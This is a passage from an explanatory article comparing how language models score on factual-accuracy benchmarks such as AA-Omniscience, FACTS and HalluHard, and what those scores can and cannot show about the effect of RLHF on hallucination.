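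Models with the same overall ability can differ in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied on the Intelligence Index and scored 44 and 43 on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Fable 5.1 was more accurate but also gave more wrong answers, about 24 per 100 questions. Given its score and an accuracy of at most about 65%, GPT-6 Astra can have given no more than about 22.

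Two versions of one model show the same trade more precisely. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the accuracy and hallucination rates of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, from which we can calculate the number of errors:

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43.4 |

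Fable 5.1 answered more often, which added 1.8 right answers and 1.8 wrong ones per 100 questions, so its score at this penalty didn't change. It would seem more reliable to a user who saw only its accuracy and much less reliable to one who saw only its hallucination rate.

### Differences between subjects

A good overall score doesn't guarantee a good score in every subject. Jackson and colleagues tested models from 2025 in six subjects, and the top models in those subjects came from three different laboratories. The researchers advise people to choose a model for the subject they need.

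Artificial Analysis now publishes a chart that compares models' scores within each subject. It can show which model does best in law, but not whether law is generally harder for models than medicine, because the firm scales each subject separately.

Small differences within a subject may also be due to chance. The 3,000 questions cover six subjects, an average of 500 each. A model that answers 79% correctly would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points on 500 questions, and about 9.5 points on the 71 questions in an average topic. A hospital choosing between two models would need a larger test made up of the kind of questions it would ask them.

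### Memory and search

Google's FACTS suite tests models on four tasks: answering from memory, answering with web search, answering from a supplied document and describing images. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro led at the launch in December 2025, with an overall score of 68.8%. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a summary by a network of journalists and programmers, gives the scores for three models, all of which have since been overtaken by newer ones:

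| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |

The best and worst models in the table were 46 points apart when answering from memory but only 11 points apart with search. This gives some support to the view that it doesn't matter whether a model has stored facts if it can look them up.

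The memory and search questions are different, so the table doesn't show how much search would have helped on the same question. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory and 55% fewer with search. Combined with Gemini 3 Pro's scores, these figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 64% on both tasks. Search questions are therefore not easier for every model, and some of the gain with search must come from changes in the model or its search tools.

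Accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Opus 4.5, with 30.6% accuracy, may have given many wrong answers or often declined to answer. On SimpleQA Verified, which also tests memory, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a large gain, but how much more reliable the model became depends on how many of the other 27.9% of questions it answered wrongly and how many it declined to answer.

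### Checking the citations

*HalluHard* (2026) gives a more direct comparison by testing the same model with and without search. It contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A separate model then plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, as described in The Decoder's *new benchmark shows ai models still hallucinate far too often*. An invented detail in the first answer can lead to further errors in the next two, a problem that single-question tests miss.

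The benchmark checks factual claims against references. A claim counts as a hallucination if either the reference or the content fails the check. For example, a model might cite a court case that doesn't exist, or cite a real case for a rule that the court never laid down. A reader who checks only that the case exists would miss the second error.

The best combination tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search hallucinated in 38.2%. Rates also varied with model size, reasoning effort, turn in the conversation and question type. These models date from around the end of 2025, so the figures are not estimates for Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

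Search roughly halved Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on *HalluHard*, which is much better evidence for the value of search than the FACTS table. Opus 4.5 had the weakest memory score of the three models in that table, yet it produced the best result on *HalluHard* once it could search. A model evidently doesn't need an exceptional memory to do relatively well with sources, although Opus 4.5's low memory score may partly reflect a habit of abstaining, which would also help on *HalluHard*.

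But a rate of 30% with search also means that looking things up doesn't solve the problem. Retrieval shifts much of the difficulty from storing facts to using them. A model that has found a forty-page medical guideline still has to pick out the recommendation for the right patient and report it accurately. Long documents test these skills.

Memory can also affect whether a model searches. A model that searches only when it is unsure might answer from memory when it is confidently wrong, as Gemma was about the maker of the Volvo B58. If it does search, knowing that Volvo has a separate bus company would help it recognise the right page.

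AA-Omniscience allows no search, so it gives a poor estimate of the error rate of an assistant that routinely looks things up. It is more relevant to an assistant that has no internet access or that decides for itself when to search.

### Right every time

Most factual benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience, test models once on each question, but users may get a different answer if they ask again. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. Rojas reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (December 2026) that the best model, from a company other than Google DeepMind, scored 92.4%.

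This is a demanding standard even for easy questions. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 90% chance of being right ten times in a row, but only a 37% chance of being right a hundred times in a row. To have a 90% chance of a hundred right answers in a row, it would need to be right 99.9% of the time.

Training can improve such scores without teaching a model any facts. Under the odds rule, tuning can make a model give its most likely answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. On easy questions the most likely answer is usually right, so the model would be right more consistently. Asked for a minor poet's birthday, the model might repeat one wrong date instead of giving several, and a user who asked twice would no longer be warned by seeing different answers.

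### What a score can say about RLHF

We can't tell from any of these results how much RLHF helped or harmed a model's accuracy. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 differ in their pretraining text, size and every later stage of training, and their developers don't publish full details of any of these. A lower error rate could come from raters who rewarded caution, from a correctness reward with a penalty for guessing, or from better pretraining.

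A score may combine answers from more than one model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's service could pass requests flagged by its safety systems to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks in the Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The firm tested Fable 5.2 with a similar fallback switched on.

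Among models whose parameters are public, Artificial Analysis finds that size correlates strongly with accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Fable 5 took the lead in June mainly by answering more questions correctly. This fits the evidence that larger models encode more facts in pretraining, though they may also receive more or better training after pretraining.

Thinking effort is easier to isolate, because users can change it without changing the model's parameters. Fable 5.2 answered 77%, 78% and 79% of the questions correctly at its high, extra-high and maximum settings, with main scores of 64, 65 and 67. Training can't explain these differences, but they are small, and the main score of 67 has a margin of error of about 2.4 points from sampling alone. Testing all three settings on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

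Hallucination rates could differ widely because of post-training alone. Wei and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, described earlier, show how much. Applying Artificial Analysis' formula to their results without documents gives these rates:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 78% |
| Two-way reward, which never favours abstaining | 36.7% | 100% |
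| Three-way reward, which puts abstaining above a wrong answer | 31.0% | 30% |

All three versions had the same pretraining, and their accuracy varied by less than 6 points, but their hallucination rates ranged from 30% to 100%. Differences in how developers reward abstention could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. That would be an effect of post-training, but not necessarily of RLHF, since Wei and colleagues used a correctness reward. A low hallucination rate in a released model is a reasonable sign that its developers trained it to abstain, but doesn't show whether they used human preferences.

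To measure the effect of preference tuning, testers would need checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage of training. They could give every copy the same questions and count how many answers changed from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or to "I don't know". If wrong answers increased between the supervised copy and the preference-tuned one, preference tuning would be the likely cause. They could also test whether each copy had encoded the facts it got wrong, to separate a loss of recall from a greater willingness to guess.

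The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints of Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after training with correctness rewards, so the stages can be compared. OpenAI's results for GPT-3 and InstructGPT made a similar comparison possible in 2022.

Even with checkpoints, the comparison has limits. A base model may fail a question because the format is unfamiliar, so testers need to give it examples. Each stage also builds on the one before, so preference tuning might have affected Tülu 3 differently if the correctness rewards had come first. Tülu 3 also started from models that Meta released in 2024, which encode fewer facts than the strongest models of 2026. To make the same comparison on those newer models, outside testers would need either the checkpoints or the developers' published results for each stage.
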